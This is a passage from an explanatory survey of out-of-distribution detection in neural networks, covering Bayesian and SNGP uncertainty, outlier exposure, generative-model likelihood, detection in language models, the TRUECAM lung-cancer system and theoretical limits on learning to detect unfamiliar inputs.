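Bayesian methods give the idea a formal basis. Instead of one set of network weights w, they use a probability distribution over all the weights that are plausible given the training data D, and average the predictions:

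p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so practical methods approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout switches off some of the network's units at random, repeats the prediction several times and measures how much the answers vary. In *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a version that switched off 10% of the units in two added layers and ran each image tile five times. This version ran about a fifth as fast as an ordinary network.

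For their own system they used a spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP), which needs only one run. It is meant to prevent feature collapse, in which a network maps a strange input onto almost the same features as a familiar one. SNGP limits how much each layer can stretch its input, with the aim of keeping distances between features in proportion to distances between inputs:

L₁‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂‖x₁ − x₂‖

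The last layer then computes the similarity between two inputs as exp(−‖h₁ − h₂‖²/2), where h₁ and h₂ are their features. The similarity is 0.61 for features at distance 1 and 0.01 at distance 3, so the training data has almost no influence on the prediction for an input far from all of it, and the uncertainty stays high.

### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

All the methods so far can work without any unfamiliar examples. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich introduced in 2018, adds a large and varied collection of them to the training. The network learns to classify familiar inputs as usual and to give every class the same probability on the outliers. Its loss is

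L = average over familiar inputs of [−log p_y(x)] + λ × average over outliers of [−(1/C) Σ_c log p_c(x)]

where y is the right label and λ sets how much the outliers count. The cat-and-dog classifier would see aeroplanes and bicycles during training and learn to answer 50% for both classes.

However, the network may learn only what those particular outliers look like. Lee and Kang measured this with a simple linear detector on the features of trained classifiers. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the detector's AUROC was 98.9% when they fitted it on half of an unfamiliar dataset and tested it on the other half, but 91.7% when they fitted it only on other unfamiliar datasets. Their VarRatio method, which uses no outliers, scored 89.1% on the same images, so about three quarters of the detector's apparent gain over VarRatio disappeared. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the detector's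 AUROC fell from 94.5% to 74.7%, below VarRatio's 80.8%.

They explain the loss with geometry. Let Δ_t be the arrow in feature space from the average familiar input to the average input of an unfamiliar dataset t. A linear detector fitted on dataset t points along that arrow. One fitted on the other datasets points along their average arrow, which lies at some angle θ_t to Δ_t. Measured in units of the spread of the data, the loss of separation is

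‖Δ_t‖ (1 − cos θ_t)

For detectors with access to the raw features, the average cosine was about 0.42, so datasets that all count as unfamiliar lay in quite different directions. Across 274 combinations of classifier and detector input, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the measured losses.

In another experiment, Lee and Kang gave one detector the distances from an input to every class in a fixed order, and another the same distances sorted by size. Only the fixed order shows which class is nearest. On ImageNet, the fixed-order detector's AUROC fell by 8.3 points on a new dataset, while the sorted detector's fell by 3.1. The fixed-order detector had apparently learned which known classes the sample outliers tended to resemble, which helps little with outliers from elsewhere. Using sample outliers only to choose a single constant, on a designated validation set, caused no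 measurable loss, so the results do not count against every use of them.

### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns the distribution of the training data. Many such models can assign a probability or a density p(x) to a new input, so log p(x) is the obvious score for how familiar the input is. For text, this score is the sum of each word's log-probability given the words before it, Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

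Likelihood works surprisingly badly for detecting unfamiliar images. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists an average AUROC of 48% for the likelihood under a diffusion model, slightly worse than guessing. Researchers have therefore modified the score. One modification, the likelihood ratio log p_in(x) − log p_base(x), compares a model of the familiar data with a broader model to remove the effect of whatever makes an input probable in general.

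Typicality tests ask instead whether the density around an input behaves as it does around ordinary samples. Barkley and colleagues use the statistic

T(x) = ‖s(x)‖² / κ(x)

where s is the slope of log p at x and κ measures its curvature. For a standard bell curve in d dimensions, s(x) = −x and κ = d, so T(x) = ‖x‖²/d. Ordinary samples have a squared length close to d, which makes T close to 1. The single most probable point, at the centre, has T = 0, so a typicality test can flag it even though its likelihood is the highest of all. Their detector, ReSCOPED, applies this test to the features of a large pretrained network instead of to pixels, using a small diffusion model that trains in about two minutes.

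### Class names instead of a trained classifier

CLIP classifies pictures using class names that a user types in. One network turns the picture into a vector, and another does the same for each name. The program then computes the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and each name's vector, and applies softmax to turn the similarities into probabilities. The largest probability can serve as the familiarity score, as in an ordinary classifier.

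Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, extend this with names for things that might turn up but do not belong. If p_i is the probability of label i after softmax over the K real labels and L invented ones, their score is

S(x) = max_{i ≤ K} p_i − 0.25 × max_{k > K} p_k

If the user typed "cat" and "dog" and the invented labels include "vehicle", most of the probability for an aeroplane image can go to "vehicle", which gives the image a low score. A language model that accepts images proposes the invented labels. For near-OOD inputs, it receives a typical picture of each known class. For far-OOD inputs, Xu and colleagues found that such pictures kept its suggestions too close to the known classes, so they instead prompted it with an image generator's picture of something unrelated.

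They tested the far-OOD version with four collections of familiar pictures (birds, cars, food and pets) against photographs of nature, scenes and textures. The new method's average AUROC was 99.56%, compared with 98.64% for softmax over the real labels alone and 99.54% for the highest similarity, which uses neither softmax nor invented labels. The highest similarity did slightly better than the new method on birds and pets and slightly worse on cars and food. The worked example with the logits helps to explain why it also did better than softmax over the real labels. Softmax over 200 bird names shows which name fits best but not whether any of them fits, while the raw similarity keeps that information.

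### Detection inside language models

A model that writes text has no fixed list of classes, so researchers often use perplexity to detect unfamiliar inputs. Perplexity is high when the model assigned a low probability to the words it produced. Jie Ren and colleagues found that a model for summarising BBC articles often gave "All images are copyrighted" as its summary of CNN articles. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested perplexity on such a model. Perplexity had an AUROC of 42% at telling CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC ones, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

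Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to the task. An article has many acceptable summaries, so the model spreads probability over many wordings even when the article is familiar. In translation, where the source sentence determines much of the output, perplexity did better and had the lowest FPR95 of the older methods they tested.

The alternative is to use the model's internal activity. A language model represents each token (a word or part of one) as a vector, and earlier methods averaged these vectors before computing a Mahalanobis distance. Averaging can hide what makes a text unusual. In an example by Hofmann and colleagues, every familiar text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no method that starts from the average can separate them.

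AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one, a technique called attention pooling. For a learned direction w, each token z gets a weight proportional to exp(β w·z), so tokens that point along w count for more. If w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the tokens of a familiar text have the values w·z = 2 and −2, so their weights are 0.98 and 0.02 and their weighted average is 1.93. Both tokens of an unfamiliar text have the value 0, so their average is 0 and the two kinds of text are now easy to tell apart. The full method uses many directions. It squares the difference between the text's weighted average and that of the whole training collection for each direction, then adds up the squares across directions. With β = 0 and as many directions as the vectors have dimensions, this reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

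On the summarising model, Hofmann and colleagues tested how well detectors could distinguish BBC articles from four other sources, including forum posts and chat transcripts. AP-OOD had an average AUROC of 98.9% and an FPR95 of 4.7%, compared with 88.4% and 39.7% for the Mahalanobis distance on plain averages. In translation the improvement was small, and AP-OOD still accepted 70% of the unfamiliar sentences when set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Some of those unfamiliar sentences were ordinary news, which may differ little from the training text. The models were also tiny by current standards.

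Shaheen and Mendelson use sparse autoencoders, which re-express the activity of a layer as a long list of features, only a few of them active at once. People can often describe what such a feature responds to, for example "company acquisitions". For each layer of Google's Gemma 2 model, Shaheen and Mendelson kept the ten most active features. From familiar texts alone, they then estimated how often feature i in one layer accompanies feature j in the next:

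p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD)

C(i, j) is the number of texts in which features i and j are both active, N(i) is the sum of these counts over all j, D is the number of features, and α gives pairs that never occurred a nonzero probability. A text is suspicious if the average of −log p(j | i) over its active pairs is high.

Shaheen and Mendelson compared the feature method with a likelihood ratio between Gemma 2 and a copy fine-tuned on the familiar texts. When one of four news topics was familiar and the others were not, the smaller Gemma 2 model had an average AUROC of 92% with the feature method and 77% with the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio did better when the unfamiliar texts came from different sources. For film reviews against newsgroup posts, its AUROC was 99.8%, compared with 92% for the feature method. The feature method was weakest on CLINC150, a set of requests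 to a digital assistant sorted into 150 narrow types, where its AUROC was 74%. Shaheen and Mendelson think the features are too coarse to tell such specific requests apart.

An advantage of the method is that a person can inspect its mistakes. The technology articles that looked most like business news were mainly about company earnings, and their active features concerned finance. Such errors reflect the overlap between the topics as much as any flaw in the detector.

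*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies detection to safety by treating unusual prompts as potentially harmful. The system learns only from safe prompts. At a threshold that caught 95% of the offensive texts in OffensEval, a collection of social media posts, it wrongly flagged 2% of safe texts, while the best comparison system flagged 75%. However, the safe texts were instructions to an assistant, so the detector could have separated many of them from the posts by genre. The approach may also miss harmful requests that are ordinary in form and flag harmless ones that are strange.

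### What scale and pretraining have changed

The largest recent gains have come from better features. DINOv3 is a family of image models trained on a vast collection of unlabelled pictures. Barkley and colleagues left these models unchanged and used one of the simplest scores, the Mahalanobis distance to the average of all familiar inputs, which needs no class labels. With 200 ImageNet classes as familiar and two near-OOD sets (SSB-hard and NINCO) as unfamiliar, the average AUROC was 71% for the small model, 80% for the medium one and 89% for the large one.

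The choice of detector mattered less as the models grew. ReSCOPED was 9 points worse than the simple distance with the small model, 4 points better with the medium one and only half a point worse with the large one. These results are also more favourable to the Mahalanobis distance, which was among the weakest methods on ResNet-50. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports a similar result for nearest neighbours, which had an average AUROC of 92% on four far-OOD sets with the features of DINOv2, an earlier model in the same family.

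The table shows some of the higher scores from 2025 and 2026. The rows use different data, so the table doesn't rank the methods.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Model and detector | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ImageNet classes | Near: SSB-hard and NINCO | DINOv3 (large), distance to overall average | 88.7% | Barkley and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | Near: CIFAR-100 | DINOv3 (large), distance to overall average | 97.0% | Barkley and colleagues |
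| Birds, cars, food, pets | Far: nature, scenes, textures | CLIP with invented labels | 99.6% | Xu and colleagues |
| BBC articles | Other news, forum posts, chats | PEGASUS summariser, AP-OOD | 98.9% | Hofmann and colleagues |
| CLINC150 requests | Requests outside the 150 types | Qwen3-4B, distance to overall average | 90.3% | Barkley and colleagues |

Larger models do not always detect unfamiliar inputs better. On CLINC150, the same simple distance scored 79% with BERT, a language model from 2018, and 90% with the much larger Qwen3-4B. But on another text benchmark, which contrasts film reviews with text from other sources, it scored 97% with BERT and 95% with Qwen3-4B. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the large DINOv3 model scored 98.3%, slightly below the small one's 99.7%. Shaheen and Mendelson's feature method also did worse on news topics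 with the larger Gemma 2 model, with an average AUROC of 85% instead of 92%.

DINOv3's pretraining data probably included pictures of many of the animals and objects in NINCO, which count as unfamiliar only because they are not on the list of 200 classes. As with CLIP, high scores therefore show that a model can tell whether an image belongs to one of the listed classes, but are weaker evidence that it would notice something its pretraining had not covered.

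### TRUECAM: detection in cancer diagnosis

TRUECAM, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026, applies several of these methods to a medical version of the cat-and-dog problem. The two most common subtypes of non-small cell lung cancer are adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. A classifier trained to tell them apart on microscope slides has only those two labels, so it will still label a slide of healthy tissue as one of the two cancers if someone submits one by mistake.

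The program divides each slide into small tiles. In the version based on Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, an SNGP computes the features, and a clustering step removes tiles that carry little information about the subtype, such as inflamed tissue without tumour cells. This step discards about two thirds of the tiles. The program then scores the whole slide and rejects it if it looks unfamiliar.

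Slides that pass go to conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The developers compute 1 − p for some patients with known diagnoses, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the right subtype. With 100 such patients and a permitted error rate of 5%, the 96th smallest value becomes the threshold. For a new patient, the set includes every subtype for which 1 minus the classifier's probability is no higher than the threshold. If the set includes both subtypes, the system abstains and a pathologist decides. The set will contain the right label at least 95% of the time if the new patients come from the same source as the 100.

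The ordinary classifier got 14 of the 89 test patients wrong. TRUECAM got fewer than 4 wrong and abstained on about 15. The test patients all had cancer, so this part of the result concerns error detection, not unfamiliar inputs.

As unfamiliar inputs, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used 218 slides of normal tissue from near lung tumours, which makes the test realistic and fairly hard. The AUROC was 96.0% with Inception-v3, and it rose to 98.3% with UNI and 99.3% with CONCH, two larger models pretrained on many kinds of pathology images. With Inception-v3, the best score for detecting unfamiliar slides was the highest class probability, averaged over the tiles. It beat the SNGP's own uncertainty estimate, which reached 91.0%. The uncertainty estimate did better with UNI and CONCH, so the best score depended on the features even within one system.

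When normal and cancer slides were mixed in equal numbers and the detector was not used, the share of slides whose set contained the right label fell from the target of 95% to 47.7%. This is about what one would expect, since the normal slides had no right label to include and the sets covered about 95% of the cancer slides. With the detector's threshold set to catch 98% of the normal slides, coverage rose to 93.1%, but the detector also rejected 13.1% of the cancer slides. A further correction, which makes the system abstain more often to allow for normal slides the detector misses, brought coverage close to 95% for every mixture tested.

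Normal slides would presumably be much rarer in a hospital. If they were 1 in 100, the same arithmetic gives coverage of about 94% without any detector, and catching that one slide would mean sending about 13 valid ones to a pathologist. That may still be worthwhile for cancer, but the benefit depends on how common the mistake is. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also warn that a threshold chosen in testing may not work as well on other kinds of unfamiliar slide, and they have not yet tested the system with pathologists in practice.

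## Why do detectors fail, and can the task be learned at all?

Most of the detectors described so far use a classifier trained only on familiar inputs. Li and colleagues argue that this approach is wrong in principle, because such a classifier learns only what separates its own classes. Detectors that use its features measure how far an input lies from the training data in feature space, while those that use its logits measure uncertainty about which known label applies. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from a different source, although both are often higher when it did.

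### What a classifier has no reason to learn

Li and colleagues trained a network on three of the CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks), and it labelled 95% of test pictures correctly. They then showed it dogs, which share most of the features that separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, presumably things like fur and legs. In a two-dimensional plot of the feature space, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In a similar test, a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it gave real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated the two.

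A network with 1,000 classes has to learn many more features, so Li and colleagues also examined four ImageNet classifiers. To estimate how much useful information the features contained, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A real detector can't be trained this way, because nobody knows the unfamiliar inputs in advance. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate ImageNet pictures from those in ImageNet-OOD, which show new classes in a similar style. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features.

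That conclusion is too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only draw a flat boundary. Suppose familiar inputs cluster at −2 and 2 along one feature, while unfamiliar ones cluster at 0. A linear score can only rise or fall along that feature, so it does no better than guessing, but the distance to the nearest familiar cluster separates the two groups perfectly. The oracle's error is therefore a rough estimate of what the features lack, and some detectors could do better than the oracle.

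A second problem is that, even when the features contain the right information, familiar data alone are not enough to identify which differences will matter. Li and colleagues reduced the features to the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions along which the data varied most, and kept whichever number gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. However, they needed the unfamiliar pictures to make this choice, and it did not carry over to other kinds of pictures. For one network, the 32 directions that helped to detect ImageNet-OOD made the detection of textures and nature photographs worse. Lee and Kang's detectors also lost accuracy when the unfamiliar data changed.

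Logits have a different weakness: they can make a familiar picture look unfamiliar when it is only hard to label. Many ImageNet pictures show objects from several classes, so it is reasonable for a classifier to give no label high confidence. When Li and colleagues compared only these pictures with ImageNet-OOD, logit methods had an AUROC of about 0.6. The classifiers also made the opposite mistake, and were as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of their classes, as about familiar pictures. Across 14 networks and three unfamiliar datasets, detection using the highest class probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5%.

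Li and colleagues found similar failures with text. BART, a language model, had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and was 96% accurate on familiar pairs. At the 95% setting, four logit scores accepted about 95% of pairs from a dataset based on image captions. The scores clearly failed to detect the new source, but this may be harmless, because the caption pairs have the same three possible labels and BART may have labelled many of them correctly. The scores also accepted 83% to 88% of question-answering examples adapted from Wikipedia, which belong to a different task.

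### Larger models, ensembles and outliers

Larger models trained on more varied data reduce these errors but don't remove them. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of the highest class probability fell from 77% with an ordinary ResNet-50 to 56% with the largest DINOv2 model. With that model's features, the oracle still had an error of more than 5%, and the best practical detector did worse. Li and colleagues grant that pretraining on many classes is useful, since a network trained to distinguish more classes has more features that can help detect a new one.

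Ensembles and Bayesian methods look more promising because they estimate the uncertainty that the training data leave. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty is still about the label, and that it should shrink as the training data grow, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They tested this with a Bayesian last layer that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks using features from an ImageNet network. As they added familiar data, the range of plausible weights narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network.

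The objection holds only if enough data would determine every weight that matters. If every cat in the training set were grey and every dog brown, no number of such pictures would show whether colour or shape should decide the label, so the networks in an ensemble could continue to give a brown cat different labels. But they might all label an aeroplane a dog, so this reply supports using ensembles only to detect novelty that affects the choice between known labels.

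In Li and colleagues' tests, outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about sample outliers, improved the detection of most new classes. It also lowered accuracy on familiar pictures, and accuracy on restyled or corrupted pictures of known classes fell by more than 10%. Training the network to be uncertain about strange-looking pictures evidently made it worse at classifying those it could have got right, so improving OOD detection can worsen OOD generalisation.

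One could instead add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of "anything else". It assigned bottles and cans to the extra class, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups.

These results show that a score based on a classifier isn't guaranteed to be right, though it may still be right most of the time. They also apply less strongly to systems that learn from more than labels. The best near-OOD results in the previous section came from DINOv3, which was trained on unlabelled images. That training didn't encourage it to discard all the information that doesn't help separate a fixed set of classes.

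### Confidence far from the training data

One might expect detection to become easy when an input is extremely unlike the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the opposite can happen. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and inside each region its logits are linear functions of the input:

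z = Vx + a

where the matrix V and the vector a differ from region to region. Multiplying an input by ever larger numbers moves it along a straight line away from the origin. The line eventually enters a region that it never leaves, and from then on each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two rates are exactly equal, the gap between the top logit and the others grows without limit, and the top softmax probability approaches 1.

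For example, suppose the logit for "cat" is 0.3t and the logit for "dog" is 0.1t + 0.5 at distance t along such a line. The probability of "cat" is 43% at t = 1, 82% at t = 10 and 99.99% at t = 50, although the input has only moved further from anything in the training set. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no region's matrix V has two identical rows. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that the predictions of trained ReLU networks that are very wide and fully connected also become linear along any direction from the origin.

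Hein and colleagues show that this behaviour depends on the type of network. In a radial basis function network, like the last layer of the SNGP in TRUECAM, each training example's influence fades with distance, through terms of the form exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²). Far from all the examples x_l, every logit approaches zero, so the classes become equally probable.

The theorem has a limited bearing on images, because it needs inputs that can grow indefinitely. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a picture can't move outwards forever. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied what happens with more ordinary shifts and found that networks often become more cautious. As inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended to drift towards one constant prediction, which was close to the best guess one could make without seeing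 the input at all:

f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σ_i L(f, y_i)

where L is the training loss and y_i are the training labels. For an ordinary classifier, f* is simply the share of each class in the training data. If the cat-and-dog classifier had learned from equal numbers of each, it would drift towards 50% for both.

Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, including corrupted photographs, sketches, faces and product reviews. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple model to distinguish it from the training data. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the original network's outputs came to the constant prediction. The pattern held for several architectures and loss functions. Some networks predicted a number with a margin of uncertainty, which widened on unfamiliar inputs. A general shrinking of the outputs would have narrowed the margin, so it could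 not explain this result.

Kang and colleagues propose that the signal from an unfamiliar input weakens as it passes through a network. In their account, each layer's weights respond to particular directions in feature space. Familiar inputs produce features that lie mostly along these directions, while the features of unfamiliar inputs partly miss them. The output for an unfamiliar input therefore comes mostly from the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the trained networks they examined, these constants alone gave nearly the best constant prediction.

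This tendency can be useful if the constant prediction is a safe one. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for a right label, −4 for a wrong label and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, guessing without looking at the input gives an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so abstaining is better. A network whose predictions drift towards these average rewards on unfamiliar inputs will therefore abstain more often on them, without a separate detector. Kang and colleagues report good results with this method.

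The two findings are compatible. Hein and colleagues' theorem concerns inputs of unlimited size, while Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content of inputs within a normal range, and their theory assumes inputs of limited size. The drift is also a tendency across whole datasets, with exceptions such as adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

The drift also suggests the familiarity hypothesis, which is that logit-based detectors work mainly because an unfamiliar object lacks features the network knows, and much less because the network finds anything new in it. In one network trained on six of the CIFAR-10 classes, pictures of those classes strongly activated about ten features on average, compared with about six for pictures of the other four classes.

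If this is right, detectors should make two kinds of mistake. They may raise a false alarm for a dog half hidden behind a sofa, because fewer of its features are recognisable, and they may miss an unfamiliar machine next to a dog, because all the dog's usual features are present. New classes that share many features with known ones should be the hardest to detect. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls it the "familiarity trap" when a network confidently mistakes a new class for a similar known one.

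### Why a model of the data does not solve the problem

Generative models can fail too, even though they learn what familiar inputs look like instead of how to tell their classes apart. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that such models can rate unfamiliar pictures as more probable than familiar ones. They trained Glow, a model that computes exact densities, on the CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on new CIFAR-10 pictures and on photographs of house numbers. The new CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.39, where a lower number means a higher density.

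Each picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, so that gap adds up to about 3,300 bits per picture. A typical house number therefore has about 2^3,300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 picture. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with two other kinds of generative model. It also occurred when they trained on clothing and tested on handwritten digits, and when they trained on celebrity faces and tested on house numbers. But a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 pictures a higher density than house numbers.

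They explain the result by the location and spread of the data and the curvature of the model's density. House-number pictures have similar average pixel values to CIFAR-10 pictures but vary less, so they sit near the middle of the distribution the model has learned, like the narrow bell curve inside a wider one in the first section. The difference in spread also explains the asymmetry, because a narrow model assigns low density to widely spread data.

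Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, instead attribute the failures to errors in the models' density estimates. This explanation has some merit. A source that produces only images of animals and vehicles would almost never produce one of a house number, so the true density of house numbers should be extremely low, and a model that assigns them a high density has estimated the distribution incorrectly.

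Better estimates would not be enough, though. Li and colleagues fitted a mixture of bell curves to the features of ImageNet pictures, then deliberately made the fit worse by replacing the measured covariance with a cruder one. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily as the fit got worse. They also point out that a precise model may track differences irrelevant to the user. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of dogs and cats, spread over 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that tracks breeds gives each breed of dog a hundredth of the probability of each breed of cat, so dogs look much less familiar than cats. Someone who wants to detect aeroplanes needs a model that ignores breeds.

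Typicality tests have the same difficulty. The test in the previous section flags the centre of a bell curve, but Li and colleagues note that a test could just as well check the average of an input's coordinates. That average is close to zero for ordinary samples and exactly zero at the centre, so this test would treat the centre as typical. Which property to check depends on what kind of novelty one expects.

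### Detection depends on the unfamiliar inputs too

Li and colleagues conclude that a detector should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Bayes' rule shows what this would take. If a share α of all inputs is unfamiliar, the odds that input x is one of them are

[α / (1 − α)] × [p_out(x) / p_in(x)]

where p_in and p_out are the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The training data provide information only about p_in. A detector therefore has to rely on some assumption about p_out, even if nobody states it.

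Li and colleagues criticise generative models with an example in which familiar inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar ones follow the same curve moved to a mean of 2. A perfect model of the familiar data scores inputs by their closeness to 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.855. A detector that treats larger numbers as less familiar does better, with 0.921. But if the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2, the second detector's AUROC would be 0.079, while the perfect model's would still be 0.855. Neither detector is best in general, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove more broadly that no method can guarantee better than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar distributions are relevant.

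Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study the problem with the standard theory of machine learning. Leaving aside errors in labelling the known classes, the risk of a detector h is its expected share of mistakes:

R(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

A detector's risk is the average of R_in, the share of familiar inputs it rejects, and R_out, the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts, weighted by how common each kind of input is. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, and a detector rejects 5% of the familiar ones and accepts 40% of the unfamiliar ones, its risk is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 8.5%. A learning algorithm receives samples of familiar inputs only. Fang and colleagues call detection learnable if some algorithm approaches the lowest achievable risk as the number of samples grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar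 distributions under consideration.

No algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. Suppose the two distributions are identical. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, the best policy is to accept everything, but if 90% are, it is to reject everything. The training samples look the same in both cases, so an algorithm can't learn which policy to follow. Fang and colleagues prove that even partial overlap between the distributions is enough to make the task unlearnable.

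Fang and colleagues show that detection can be unlearnable even when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions never overlap, so that no input could come from both. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen this result with a proof that works for any learning algorithm. Suppose that familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that an algorithm draws 1,000 of them. Now suppose instead that the familiar distribution has a gap one millionth wide, and that every unfamiliar input is the same number y inside it. Even without the gap, 1,000 samples would almost certainly miss so small an interval, so the algorithm cannot determine whether the gap exists or where it is.

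To keep its risk at or below some level λ, the algorithm must therefore be reluctant to accept any number at all. If it accepts y with probability p, its risk when the gap exists is at least αp, so p can be no more than λ/α. But when there is no gap, the algorithm then rejects at least a share 1 − λ/α of the familiar inputs, which makes its risk at least (1 − α)(1 − λ/α). Combining the two conditions gives

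λ ≥ α(1 − α)

No algorithm can guarantee a lower risk than this in every case, however many samples it draws. If 10% of inputs are unfamiliar, the bound is 9%. A system with no detector accepts everything and has a risk of 10%, so a universal detector can guarantee an improvement of at most one percentage point.

All learning needs assumptions, but out-of-distribution detection needs more of them than ordinary classification. Researchers often measure the flexibility of a set of classification rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is finite, an ordinary classifier given enough labelled examples can learn a rule nearly as good as the best in the set, whatever the data distribution. Fang and colleagues show that this guarantee does not carry over to detection, because the learner never sees an out-of-distribution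 example during training.

Fang and colleagues also identify cases in which detection is learnable. For detectors based on fully connected networks, and distributions that don't overlap, the condition is that the number of possible inputs is finite. A large enough sample then contains nearly every familiar input, and the learner can reject whatever it has not seen. Digital pictures technically meet this condition, but the number of possible colour pictures of the usual ImageNet size has about 360,000 digits. They conclude that one shouldn't expect a universal detection algorithm, and that different situations call for different algorithms.

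### Learning under assumptions

Garov and Chaudhuri obtain more positive results by relaxing the requirements for learnability. Uniform learnability requires one sample size, fixed in advance for a given accuracy, that is enough for every pair of distributions. Non-uniform learnability lets the number of samples depend on the distribution, so the algorithm can keep drawing samples until it has enough, though it must eventually stop and reach the desired accuracy.

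Their simplest positive result assumes that every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. The algorithm accepts an input if it is within τ of a training example and rejects it otherwise. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, so its only mistakes are rejecting familiar inputs that are more than τ from every training example. Enough samples will make these mistakes rare for any given distribution, but no fixed number is enough for all distributions, because the familiar data could form any number of widely scattered clusters.

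A fixed number does suffice if the familiar data also fit within a region of known diameter R. The proof divides the region around the data into small cubes and shows that the samples are likely to reach every cube that matters. In n dimensions, there are at most

M = (2√n × R/τ)^n

cubes, and about (M/ε) log(M/ε) samples are enough to keep the risk below ε with probability 1 − ε. If R is ten times τ and ε is 5%, this comes to about 155,000 samples in two dimensions and about 10^21 in ten. A real problem may need far fewer, but the guarantee itself is of little practical use for images.

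The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions. In every row, the familiar and unfamiliar distributions do not overlap.

| Further assumption | Can one sample size work for every case? | Can detection work if the sample size may vary? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A known minimum distance between the two | Only if the familiar data fit in a region of known size | Yes |
| A smooth density for either of the two | Only if the familiar data fit in a region of known size | Yes |
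| Familiar inputs fill a convex region (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| Familiar inputs fill a convex region and have a continuous distribution | No | Yes |

The smoothness assumption matters because it allows unfamiliar inputs to come arbitrarily close to familiar ones, as near-OOD inputs do. It limits how quickly a density f can change:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C‖x − y‖^γ

for known constants C and γ. Unfamiliar inputs have a density of zero at any point where familiar ones occur, so if their density is smooth, they must also be rare close by. The algorithm can then safely accept small regions around its training examples.

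A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. When the familiar inputs fill a convex region, the algorithm can accept everything inside the convex hull of its samples, which is the smallest convex region containing them. This fails if nearly all the data lie exactly on the edge of a circle, because a new point on the edge almost never falls inside the hull of the earlier ones. A continuous distribution rules this out because it puts no probability on the edge itself. In many dimensions, the algorithm may still need an enormous number of samples because new points rarely fall inside the hull (see the first section).

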